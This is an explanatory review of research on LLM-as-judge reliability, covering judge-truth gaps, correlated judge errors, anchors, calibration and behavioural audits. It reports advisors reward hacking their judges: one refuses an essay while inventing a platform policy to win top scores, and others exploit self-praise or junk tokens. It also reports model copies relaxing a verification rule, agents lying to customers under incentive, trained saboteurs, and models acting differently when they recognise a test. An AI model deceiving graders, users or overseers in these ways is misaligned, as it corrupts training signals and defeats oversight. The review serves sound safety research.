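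The exact thresholds are uncertain. In a separate run, Pu and colleagues kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then let through 5%. Accuracy at step 500 was 0.48, compared with 0.69 under a strict filter throughout. Oddly, the same 5% did little harm when it was let through from the start, so runs may vary a lot.

A strict filter can also leave the model short of new problems. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the model's programs were still entering the training pool, and learning stalled. Pu and colleagues suggest bringing in tasks from outside rather than relaxing the filter. No interpreter can check essays or advice. The nearest equivalent is SCOPE's check on whether a task is clear and relevant, but a frozen language model performs that check, so the share of bad tasks it lets through depends on that model's judgement.

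## How does the reward come apart from the truth?

The reward can rise because answers improve, because the judge becomes more lenient, or because wrong answers become more convincing. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) found that training can make wrong answers convincing enough to fool a separate, frozen judge too.

The questions came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. In each of two rounds, the small open model Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged them without seeing the correct answer. DPO then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou deliberately kept the model's accuracy near 20% by switching off its reasoning mode while it wrote, so that the judge would have many wrong answers it could accept. The same model gets 93% of these problems right when it has to solve them as a judge.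 The answer key to 1,319 test questions served as the anchor, a trusted check that plays no part in training.

Averaged over three runs, the judge's pass rate on the test questions rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. To find out whether the answers or the judge had changed, Zhou had a copy of the judge from before training grade answers to 128 of the questions. It accepted 65% of the untrained model's wrong answers and 89% of the trained model's. The wrong answers that passed after training were neatly laid out and shorter on average than before, with mistakes in the arithmetic.

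In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded answers that exactly matched the answer key and kept everything else the same. The judge-truth gap barely changed and accuracy rose by about three points, so the inflation came from the judge's reward and not from DPO. The inflation doesn't happen in every run. With Gemma-3-12B as both advisor and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two.

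### Why the gap has a ceiling

Suppose half of an advisor's answers are correct, and the judge passes 95% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones, or 62.5% overall. If training raises the pass rate for wrong answers to 85%, the overall pass rate rises to 90%, which looks like a large improvement on its own. But accuracy is still 50%, and the judge-truth gap has grown from 0.125 to 0.40.

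If $a$ is the advisor's accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $m$ the share of correct answers that it rejects, then

$$\text{gap} = (1-a)\,f - a\,m \;\le\; 1-a$$

The gap widens each time the judge accepts a wrong answer and narrows each time it rejects a correct one. It is largest when the judge accepts every answer, and it then equals the share of answers that are wrong. This maximum is 0.50 in the example. In Zhou's main experiment, the maximum was about 0.80, and the gap reached 0.735.

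A small gap doesn't imply an accurate judge, because the two kinds of error cancel out. If the judge in the example rewarded 70% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones, the gap would be zero.

### Errors that judges share

A second judge from another developer helps only if it rejects the wrong answers that the first one accepts. Zhou had several other models judge the same answers. The figures below are from one run.

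| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the judge in training | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

In this run, the trio's best, requiring all three judges to agree was barely stricter than using Llama alone. Across three runs, the trio accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers after training. When Zhou used the trio's joint verdict as the reward, the advisor learned to satisfy all three judges at once. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy did not change. Qwen3-14B, which was not used in that reward, accepted 56% of wrong answers before training and 85% after.

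Zhou explains this by assuming that every judge responds to how plausible an answer looks. Imagine that half of the wrong answers look plausible, and that each of three judges accepts 90% of these and 10% of the others. Each judge then accepts half of the wrong answers. If their mistakes were unrelated, all three would accept the same wrong answer only 12.5% of the time, but here they do so

$$0.5 \times 0.9^3 + 0.5 \times 0.1^3 \approx 36.5\%$$

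of the time. An advisor that makes all its wrong answers look plausible raises this to 73%. Under the same assumption, Zhou proves that a majority vote can't escape the problem, and neither can any other rule under which an extra vote to accept never counts against an answer.

The experiments show that wrong answers which fool one judge often fool others. The explanation that a single signal causes this overlap is an argument rather than an experimental result. Most of the three judges' failure on arithmetic doesn't depend on the overlap. Each judge had become so lenient towards wrong answers that three judges with unrelated mistakes would still all have accepted 47% of them, compared with the actual 55%. The overlap was clearer on programming problems, where all three judges accepted 16% of an untrained model's wrong programs, 2.4 times the rate expected if their mistakes were unrelated.

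Language models also make the same mistakes without being trained against a judge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Grading models against another model's answers instead of the answer key gave models weaker than the judge grades that were too high, because shared mistakes counted as correct.

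*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even more overlap. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. (Weak models can drag down a vote even when their mistakes are unrelated, so the loss to the best model isn't all due to shared errors.)

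### A judge that answers first

Zhou proposes having the judge commit to its own answer before comparing it with the advisor's. When told only to recompute the answer and to reject when unsure, the judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer first, it accepted 1.2%. The judge could see the advisor's answer in both cases, so Zhou attributes the difference to the commitment.

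If the judge's answer doesn't depend on the advisor's, the judge accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. The share of the advisor's wrong answers it accepts therefore can't exceed its own error rate on the questions the advisor gets wrong. A judge that solves 93% of those questions accepts at most 7% of the wrong answers. How close a judge comes to this limit depends on how often its mistakes match the advisor's. If a judge fails on 30% of these questions and 60% of its failures match the advisor's mistake, it accepts 18% of the wrong answers. Training could push the advisor towards more of these shared mistakes.

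Zhou also tested the idea as a training reward, with a judge that solved each question without seeing the advisor's answer. In three runs it accepted none of the roughly 380 wrong answers in the audit, and with Gemma as the advisor it accepted about 0.5%. This stopped the reward from inflating, but the advisor's accuracy didn't improve in either case.

The fix also requires a judge that can do the task. In a test without training, judges picked the best of 16 programs for each problem. Answering first narrowed the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but widened it from 0.59 to 0.64 for one with 1.7 billion. On GSM8K, the judge was far better at the task than the advisor, whereas scalable oversight is meant for judges that are weaker than the model they oversee. A developer with such a strong judge could train the advisor on the judge's answers instead. Some of the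 benefit may come from extra computation. In the Gemma experiment, the judge that solved the problems itself could reason for up to 2,048 tokens (word fragments), while the ordinary judge had 256.

### When no answer can be matched

The fix works only if a program can compare two final answers, so Zhou leaves open-ended writing to future work. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues at Yale and Meta, March 2026) studied advisors trained on open-ended writing requests. It used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as a stand-in for the truth. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to predict its scores, then judged the advisors during training. Afterwards, gpt-oss-120b graded the trained advisors on new requests.

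Some judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. With every judge that didn't reason, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, the advisors' reward rose, but their grades from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. A larger judge only delayed the fall. Testing the judges beforehand would have given little warning of this. The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly better than a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). But of these two, only the judge with reasoning trained advisors that gpt-oss-120b continued to grade highly.

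The most successful of these advisors, based on Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to cheat. In one example, a user asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits to change in order to succeed. The advisor refused and claimed that a platform policy forbade it from writing essays. It then added a fake marker for the end of its response, a note praising the refusal, and an invented policy that banned this specific request. The grader treated the policy as real and gave the response a 9, the top score. Liu and colleagues found the same strategy throughout the more than 100 outputs they read, and rewriting the grader's instructions to warn against it didn't help.

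The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for a public benchmark called Arena-Hard. GPT-4.1 rated the advisor's creative writing above a baseline model's about 90% of the time, which placed the advisor, a small model, above Gemini 2.5. Both graders that the trick worked on are OpenAI models, so it is unclear how well it would work on others.

This experiment can't measure the gap between the judge's scores and the truth, because the grader, gpt-oss-120b, is itself a language model. People discovered the cheating only by reading the outputs. Liu and colleagues found that advisors trained with reasoning judges earned high grades from gpt-oss-120b only if the judges had first learned to imitate its reasoning. They see this as evidence for detailed supervision. But the judges may also have picked up the grader's blind spots, so that a trick that worked on them would work on the grader too.

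### A preference for the judge's own style

Judges often seem to favour their own writing. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4 compare its own responses with other models' responses after people had already picked the better of each pair. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its response, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. Their measure of self-preference is the difference between these two rates, 0.52.

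The cause may be familiarity. In tests on open models, Wataoka and colleagues found that most judges favoured text that was predictable to them (low perplexity) more than people did. For most of the models, this preference was about as strong whether the judge or another model had written the text. The researchers couldn't obtain perplexity for GPT-4, the model with the largest bias.

Much of a judge's apparent bias towards its own answers may just be uncertainty. A judge that got a question wrong often can't tell which of two answers is better, and may pick its own by chance. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judge often voted for that one too. On average, this accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference they measured, and about half of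 the earlier findings were no longer statistically significant after correcting for it. Some bias remained. On one set of open-ended questions, Gemma-2-9B had voted for its own worse answers 43.5% of the time, and 22.9 percentage points of this remained after the correction.

Newer results also conflict on whether judges favour their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge in a medical test ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding which model wrote an answer made very little difference. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models from their own family, or models that behave similarly. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), however, reports no detectable preference for a judge's own model, only for model-written text in general.

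A judge's preference for the advisor's style over everybody else's may matter less in training than it seems, because a bonus that all the advisor's answers receive cancels out under GRPO. A preference for predictable text would not cancel out, because some of the advisor's answers are more predictable than others. Training might then make the advisor's writing more uniform without making it more accurate. This is an inference, since Wataoka et al. and Roytburg et al. studied judges but did not train advisors against them.

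### Length, tone and other surface features

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained advisors against judges with known preferences. They added a bonus of 0.5 to a judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature: certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a particular format. They tested each feature on instruction-following and health questions. In six of the eight settings, the reward kept climbing while the score without the bonus levelled off or fell. On a health benchmark, the advisor trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus.

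An advisor finds a judge's preference for a surface feature sooner if that feature already tends to appear in good answers. In the instruction-following task, the favoured words took hold after about 116 training steps and self-praise after about 478. Wang and colleagues planted these biases, so the experiment shows how such preferences affect training but not how strong they are in ordinary judges. They cite reports of length bias and self-praise in real training systems.

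The best direct evidence on length comes from Kenton and colleagues, whose critics won nearly every debate with long texts until the researchers set a word limit. But judges can be fooled without extra length. In Zhou's experiments, Gemma's answers got longer in the runs where the judge's pass rate rose, while the wrong answers that Qwen's judge accepted got shorter. The evidence that fluency alone misleads judges is less direct. Wataoka and colleagues found a link between predictable text and high ratings, but they didn't vary fluency while keeping the content fixed.

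A flaw in the judge matters only if the advisor comes across it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this with judges that see the correct answer but sometimes accept junk, such as a lone curly bracket or the words "Thought process:". They predicted that training would first exploit the pattern with the highest "exposure":

$$\text{exposure} = N \times (\text{share of answers with the pattern}) \times (\text{share of these the judge accepts})$$

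With $N = 256$ answers per training step, a pattern that appears in 2% of answers and passes the judge 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step, while a pattern that appears in 0.3% of answers and passes 90% of the time earns about 0.7. In all 12 main runs where the advisor exploited a pattern, the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest pass rate in only six of those runs.

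A more accurate judge can therefore be easier to exploit. One judge graded 97.9% of the advisor's ordinary answers correctly and another graded 93.3%. The more accurate judge accepted some of the junk much more often, so advisors exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the other judge in one. Before Lyu and colleagues taught the advisors to produce the junk, though, it appeared in only 19 of 174,760 answers. Advisors that weren't taught to produce it didn't exploit a judge within 300 steps.

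### When copies approve each other's work

Two copies of a model might also come to accept each other's work without checking it. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with two copies of Qwen3.6-27B that worked together for ten episodes. In each episode, each copy solved a task and then judged the other's work. The rules allowed them to accept the work only after reading the complete log of that work, but the logs were too long to send, so the rules required them to reject it.

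The feedback showed each copy whether the other's work had been correct, and it was 87% of the time. A copy that followed the rule therefore kept getting feedback that its verdict was wrong. After a few episodes, the copies wrote themselves notes that relaxed the rule and began to accept work without the log. Both copies did so in 65% of episodes, though never in the first.

A penalty for accepting wrong work helps only if it is large. Let a correct verdict earn 1 and a wrong one −1, with an extra penalty of $\lambda$ for accepting wrong work. If the other copy is right with probability $p$, rejecting without evidence pays better only when

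$$\lambda > \frac{4p-2}{1-p}$$

This is about 11 when $p$ is 0.87 and 36 when $p$ is 0.95. The more reliable the advisor is, the stronger the judge's incentive to stop checking. Luo and colleagues instead trained the model with a reward that depends on whether the log arrived. If it did not, accepting lowers the reward by 1 and rejecting leaves it unchanged. This cut joint acceptance without the log from 65% of episodes to 1%, with no detectable loss in performance on the tasks themselves. It worked because a program could check whether the log had arrived.

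The experiment shows that copies stop checking each other when checking is not rewarded. They learned this from feedback during the conversation, before any training, and nothing suggests they favoured each other because they were copies. The stronger worry is that an advisor and a judge with the same weights could learn during training to cooperate against the developer. So far this worry seems to rest on argument rather than experiment.

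### Does high accuracy solve the problem?

One objection to Zhou's result is that the advisor was unusually bad at its task. If 90% of its answers had been right, the gap could not have exceeded 0.10. Zhou's other tests support this objection with respect to the gap. The ceilings in the table are based on accuracy before training.

| Test | Accuracy before training | Ceiling | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
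|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, reasoning off | 20.9% | 0.79 | 0.74 | 91% |
| GSM-Plus (similar problems), reasoning on | 83.6% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 54% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 89.3% | 0.11 | −0.04 | not reported |

The last column is less reassuring because, although there were fewer wrong answers with reasoning on, the judge still accepted more than half of them. This result comes from a single run.

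Lyu and colleagues found another reason easy tasks may be safer. Their advisors exploited judges in 7 of 12 runs on problems the advisors initially solved 17% of the time, and in none of 12 matching runs on problems they initially solved 76% of the time. If the judge accepts only one answer in a group of eight, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of about 2.5. If it accepts six, each gets about 0.5. A junk answer that fools the judge therefore gets a much larger advantage on hard problems, where few correct answers are accepted alongside it. These runs lasted only 300 steps and involved crude tricks, so they are weak evidence about plausible mistakes.

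Accuracy can also fall during training, which raises the ceiling. When Kenton and colleagues trained an advisor without a critic, the ceiling fell from about 0.33 to 0.27 as accuracy rose to its peak, then rose again as accuracy dropped.

A high average accuracy can hide the requests on which the judge could be misled most often. Suppose an advisor gets 95% of easy requests and 20% of hard ones right, and one request in ten is hard. Its overall accuracy is 87.5%, so the overall gap can't exceed 0.125, but the gap on hard requests can reach 0.80. The developer can't calculate either limit without an answer key.

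## How can the reliability of a trained pair be tested?

The easiest informative test of a trained advisor and judge uses an anchor of questions that have known answers and were not used in training. The advisor answers them, the judge rules on each answer, and a program compares both with the answer key. Developers should record the advisor's accuracy, the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and the share of wrong answers that it accepts, because errors can cancel out in the judge-truth gap.

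An anchor becomes less useful if developers also use it to choose between versions of the advisor. Suppose they save 20 versions, each with a true accuracy of 75%, and test each on a different set of 200 questions. The best score will be about 81% on average, through luck alone. Testing every version on the same questions reduces this effect, but developers still need to test the chosen version on new questions.

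The main limitation is that anchor questions have known answers, whereas developers want to use the pair on questions that don't. Accuracy also doesn't show why an answer was wrong, since the advisor may have lacked the knowledge to answer correctly, or may have had it and given a different answer.

### Separating lies from mistakes

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, which tests whether a model lies when it can give the correct answer. The model plays a customer-service agent. It first reads the company's policy and a customer's record, and answers a neutral question about what the customer is entitled to. It then reads a private memo, which might say that the company is under heavy pressure to cut cash refunds but never mentions lying. Finally, it talks to a simulated customer. The test counts lies only in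 cases where the model answered the neutral question correctly.

In 64 of the 112 cases, the company owes the customer what they ask for. Models nearly always answered the neutral question about this correctly, with pass rates of 89% to 100%, and without the memo they made false claims in at most 2.1% of conversations. With the memo, the average lie rate across 18 models was about 25%. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost never lied, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied slightly more than half the time. An anchor of neutral questions would not have revealed this difference, so some anchor questions should give the advisor a reason to answer wrongly.

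The neutral question covers only the entitlement. In about a third of the conversations with a lie, the agent mentioned the entitlement at some point, and the lie may have been about something else, such as an invented deadline. For the 15 models with stored transcripts, excluding these conversations lowers the lie rate from 21.9% to 14.7%.

### Calibration

A judge is calibrated if the answers it rates as 80% likely to be right are right 80% of the time. To check this, a developer groups the anchor answers by the judge's stated probability and compares each group's average probability with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average difference, weighted by the size $n_b$ of each group:

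$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Suppose the judge gives 50 answers a probability of 0.9, and 40 of them are right. It gives another 50 a probability of 0.6, and 30 of them are right. The judge's probability is off by 0.1 for the first group and exact for the second, so its average error is 0.05.

Developers need to repeat the check on answers from the trained advisor. If the advisor has learned to make wrong answers look better, perhaps only 30 of the 50 answers rated 0.9 are right. Developers could fix the calibration by reading every 0.9 as 0.6. But the 30 right answers and the 20 wrong ones would still have the same score, so the advisor couldn't learn from the scores which answers were better. Good calibration makes a judge's probabilities safer to rely on, but it doesn't make the judge better at telling right answers from wrong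 ones.

### A judge from another family

Having a different judge score the same records shows how far the results depend on the first one. The judge in KnownLieBench was GPT-5.1, which had to quote the agent's false claim before a program would count it as a lie. To test this judge and four alternatives, two people labelled 60 conversations without seeing any judge's verdicts. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

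$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement that chance would produce. GPT-5.1 agreed with people 92.8% of the time. Chance would have produced about 61%, so $\kappa$ was 0.815.

The researchers then had the alternative judges rescore stored conversations from three of the models. The table shows how far each judge's figures differed from GPT-5.1's on average. "Detection" is the share of lies that the customer noticed.

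| Judge | Kappa with people | Difference in lie rate | Difference in detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.883 | 6.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.811 | 3.4 points | 7.9 points |
| DeepSeek-chat | 0.772 | 6.4 points | 7.5 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.720 | 4.6 points | 27.1 points |

Every judge agreed on the main comparisons, for example that models lied more when told to lie than when they only had an incentive to. The exact rates were much less certain. For one combination of model and setting, the lie rate differed by 20 percentage points between judges. The largest disagreement about detection was between GPT-5.1 and another OpenAI model. Some differences arose only because the program counted Claude Haiku's badly formatted replies as "no lie".

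A developer can therefore trust a change that appears in several judges' results more than any one judge's figure. But judges from different families make many of the same errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The check was also small, with only 60 conversations, and Gemini scored a perfect 1.0 on one half but 0.638 on the other, below the researchers' minimum of 0.70.

### Changing one part at a time

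Developers can find out which part of a method produces a result by changing that part and keeping the rest. For example, Zhou's control replaced the judge's reward with an exact match to the answer key. Kim compared legal training with and without an opponent, and found no reliable benefit from the opponent.

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied what the judge could see. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant had retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't give enough information to answer. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

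Kumar and colleagues measured judges' balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's success rates on good and bad claims, using 1,100 claims that people had checked against source documents. Guessing scores 0.5. Three judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the source document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Without the document, the most expensive judge was hardly better than the cheapest, though it cost 10 to 17 times as much.

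Giving the judge a correct reference answer did not always help. On news summaries, the judge scored 0.769 with the article but only 0.618 when it also had a good reference summary. It seemed to treat true statements as errors if the reference left them out. On questions with a single right answer, a reference raised the score from 0.645 to 0.919. Testing a judge on arithmetic with an answer key may therefore reveal little about how well it judges open-ended writing.

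Removing parts one at a time can mislead when their effects overlap. Suppose that accuracy is 70% with neither of two safeguards and 80% with either or both. Removing either one when both are present changes nothing, so each looks useless. The Shapley value avoids this by averaging a part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be added, which gives each safeguard 5 percentage points here. Kumar and colleagues applied it to 166 answers, testing every combination of four changes to the judge. For language-model judges, access to the source accounted for the whole gain in errors found, and a list of specific requirements reduced false alarms the most. They did this analysis after their original prediction, which covered all four changes, had failed.

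Another test had a model revise its work on the judge's advice. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the revised work was checked by a program or against known answers. In the row without the material, the judge couldn't see the instruction, the background facts or the arithmetic problem.

| After one revision | Instructions followed | Factual questions | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revising | 84% | 77% | 88% |
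| Judge without the material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Judge with the material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| No feedback, only "revise" | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Exact feedback from the checker | 90% | 81% | 91% |

The "revise" row is the important control. Most of the four-point gain on instructions also appeared when the model simply tried again, so the gain is weak evidence of good judging. On arithmetic, this control did the most damage because the model changed many correct solutions. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Gemini, feedback without the material again lowered scores on all three tasks, while feedback with it raised them by 6 to 16 points. These models revised answers without any training, so the size of the effect on a trained advisor is unknown.

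The scoring rule also affected one of the main comparisons. Under a lenient rule for matching the judge's complaints to known errors, access to the source raised the share of errors found from 65% to 91%. Under a strict rule based on quotations, the same access lowered it from 95% to 92%. Kumar and colleagues therefore rely mainly on results that need no such matching. They also wrote down 83 predictions in advance. They tested 81 of these, and 32 came true by the standard they had set.

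### Replacing the advisor with a dishonest one

A judge trained with only one advisor may have learned to follow its advice without checking it. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with helpful and malicious advisors. The models acted on the advice, as a judge does, but had not been trained with the advisors. They had to find a safe download among websites with real viruses, pick the best of four online listings while avoiding a scam, or choose which of four code changes fixed a security flaw. The advisor, GPT-5, had the right answer and argued either for it or against it.

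Without advice, the models solved about 71% of the tasks on average. Good advice raised this to 91%, and malicious advice lowered it to about 31%. Malicious advice did the most damage in web navigation (50 percentage points) and the least in code merging (26 points). Claude Opus 4.8 lost 75 points in web navigation but only 10 in code merging, so a test on one kind of task may not predict the results on another. A model's success rate without advice did not significantly predict how well it resisted malicious advice, although 18 pairs of model and task are too few to rule out a connection.

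The models often seemed able to tell that the advice was bad. When Robinson and colleagues asked them to rate the advised action from −1 to 1, the average was −0.47 for malicious advice and 0.54 for good advice. The researchers attribute the failures to naive trust. This explanation fits some tasks better than others, because a warning that the advice might be manipulative helped with websites and shopping but made almost no difference to code.

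They also built a "vigilance harness", which prompts the model for its own choice without showing it the advice and uses a separate query to rate the advised action. If the model's choice differs from the advised action, the program follows the advisor only when trust in the advisor, $\lambda$, exceeds $\tau$, an estimate of how often the model succeeds alone. The table gives approximate solve rates, calculated from the average changes they report.

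| | No safeguard | Warning in the prompt | Vigilance harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice | 91% | 76% | 74% |
| Malicious advice | 31% | 49% | 67% |

With the harness, the models did only slightly better with good advice than with none. The update rule suggests why. If $\lambda$ starts at 0.5 and the advised action gets a positive rating $v$, then with their settings trust rises to

$$\lambda = 0.5 + \frac{v^2}{4}$$

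after one decision. A model with a $\tau$ of 0.7 would follow the advice only if $v$ were above 0.89, well above the average of 0.54 for good advice. If every task counts equally, the harness does more good than harm only when about a third or more of the advisors are malicious. Measuring resistance to bad advice alone would have hidden this cost, as a judge that rejects everything passes such a test. There were only 24 tasks, four of them in web navigation, so the percentages are rough.

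### How many answers people need to check

Human reviewers can read the advisor's ordinary output, including answers that no answer key covers. Suppose they check 200 answers that the judge accepted and find that 150 are right. The estimate is 75%, and the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{200}} \approx 0.06$$

or 6 points either way. To compare two versions of the advisor, the developer has to combine the margins of both samples, which gives $\sqrt{6^2+6^2} \approx 8.5$ points. A decline from 75% to 70% would therefore go unnoticed. For an 80% chance of detecting it, reviewers would need to check about 1,250 answers from each version.

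The test needs fewer questions if both versions answer the same ones. Suppose that on 200 shared questions, 12 answers change from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right. The decline is again 5 points, but the margin of error is only about 3.6 points, because questions that both versions get right or both get wrong add no noise.

A larger sample doesn't correct for reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers are right about 90% of answers, good and bad alike, they will measure a true accuracy of 75% as 70%, and a 5-point decline as 4 points. Detecting rare problems takes a large sample. If none of 200 answers is harmful, the true rate of harmful answers could still be about 1.5%. Reviewers should also check some rejected answers to see whether the judge is turning down good advice.

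### When expert ratings are the only standard

For philosophical arguments and questions of AI strategy, expert opinion is often the only available standard. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) contains 951 critiques of short position texts, which experts rated for centrality, strength, correctness, clarity and overall quality. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* uses these ratings to train Qwen 3.6-27B as a judge. The judge predicts a single digit from 0 to 9, and its score is the average of the digits weighted by their probabilities. Training moves the probabilities towards a bell curve around the expert's rating, because matching only the average would let the judge split its probability between 0 and 9 when the right rating was in the middle.

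Training closed about half the gap between the original Qwen model and Claude Opus 4.8 in ranking new critiques. Most of the improvement came from recognising bad ones. In one test set, the original model gave at least 0.9 out of 1 to 29% of the worst model-written critiques, compared with 10% of equally bad human-written ones. The trained judge scored none of the model-written ones that high, but there were only 58 of them, so the true rate could still be about 5%.

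The judge might have learned to recognise a model's writing style rather than a bad argument. To check, the researchers had the critiques rewritten, and the improvement persisted. It was less consistent in Mandarin translations, where the trained judge did worse than the original in two of five runs, though longer training in one run helped. These results make it unlikely that the judge had only memorised the wording, but it could still rely on some other superficial feature that rewriting doesn't remove.

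These tests measure agreement with experts. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), which uses the same dataset, compares models with a single reference rater, and a judge could match that person's ratings perfectly, including any mistakes. The researchers have not yet trained an advisor against their judge, and they expect that an advisor would find ways to exploit the judge.

### Audits of behaviour in new situations

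An advisor can pass every test on its training tasks and still behave badly elsewhere. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool for finding such behaviour in conversations of many turns. An audit runs as follows:

1. A researcher writes a "seed", a short description of a situation to test. For example, a financial adviser finds a memo saying that the company will soon push risky investments on every client to earn more fees.
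2. An auditor model plays the other people in the situation and invents the files and tools that the tested model uses.
3. The auditor responds to what the tested model does. It can also go back to an earlier point and try another approach.
4. A judge model picks out quotations from the transcript, then writes a summary and scores the behaviour on up to 36 default scales, such as deception of the user.
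5. Researchers read the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

In the first release of Petri, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models, using five models as both auditors and judges. There was slight evidence that some judges favoured models from their own family. The scores are useful mainly for comparison, because the average depends on how many seeds invite bad behaviour. To test a trained advisor, a developer would run the same seeds with the same auditor and judge before and after training. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

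One difficulty is that models may behave better when they recognise a test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) adds more realistic seeds and a classifier that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages. Together, these changes led to a median drop of 47% in how often Claude models said they were in a test. But some models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, apparently because they overlooked temptations that were now less obvious, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean better behaviour. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) goes further towards realism by continuing transcripts of real coding work, and it uses a separate judge for each behaviour.

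Developers can test the audit on models with known faults. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three and did not flag two harmless models. The saboteurs were not trained to hide their sabotage, so the result is weak evidence that an audit would catch an advisor that has learned to look good to a judge.

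Audits also need to measure more than how often bad behaviour occurs. KnownLieBench describes training a small Llama model on conversations chosen by whether GPT-5.1 had found a lie in them. The lie rate under the incentive didn't clearly change, but in conversations without the incentive, the share of lies that succeeded rose from 41% to about 77%. This happened whether the conversations were selected for lies or for honesty, so the training conversations themselves may be the cause. The size of the increase is very uncertain, with an interval of 11 to 63 percentage points, and GPT-5.1 was also the judge in the final test. Even so, an audit that only counted lies could not have detected the change.

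### When the standard is itself in dispute

These tests work best when there is an independent standard, such as the refund policies in KnownLieBench. In other experiments, Anthropic used Petri to place models in fictional organisations where they came across evidence of wrongdoing. Some models reported it to outsiders, sometimes even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Almost everyone would consider that a mistake, but people disagree about whether a model should report real fraud. Anthropic considers this generally inappropriate for current systems, partly because they often misunderstand what they see. A developer who disagreed could rewrite the judge's instructions and get the opposite scores from the same transcripts. A judge from another model family would probably agree with either set of scores if given the instructions that produced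 it.

Human review can't fully establish a pair's reliability either. Suppose reviewers approve 60% of an advisor's answers. Everyone might approve the same 60%, or each answer might please 60% of people. With one reviewer per answer, the two cases look identical. Several reviewers per answer would distinguish them, because the reviewers would agree in the first case and split in the second. But if they split, further reviews would only measure the size of the majority more precisely, and the developer would still have to decide whether the advisor should follow the majority.
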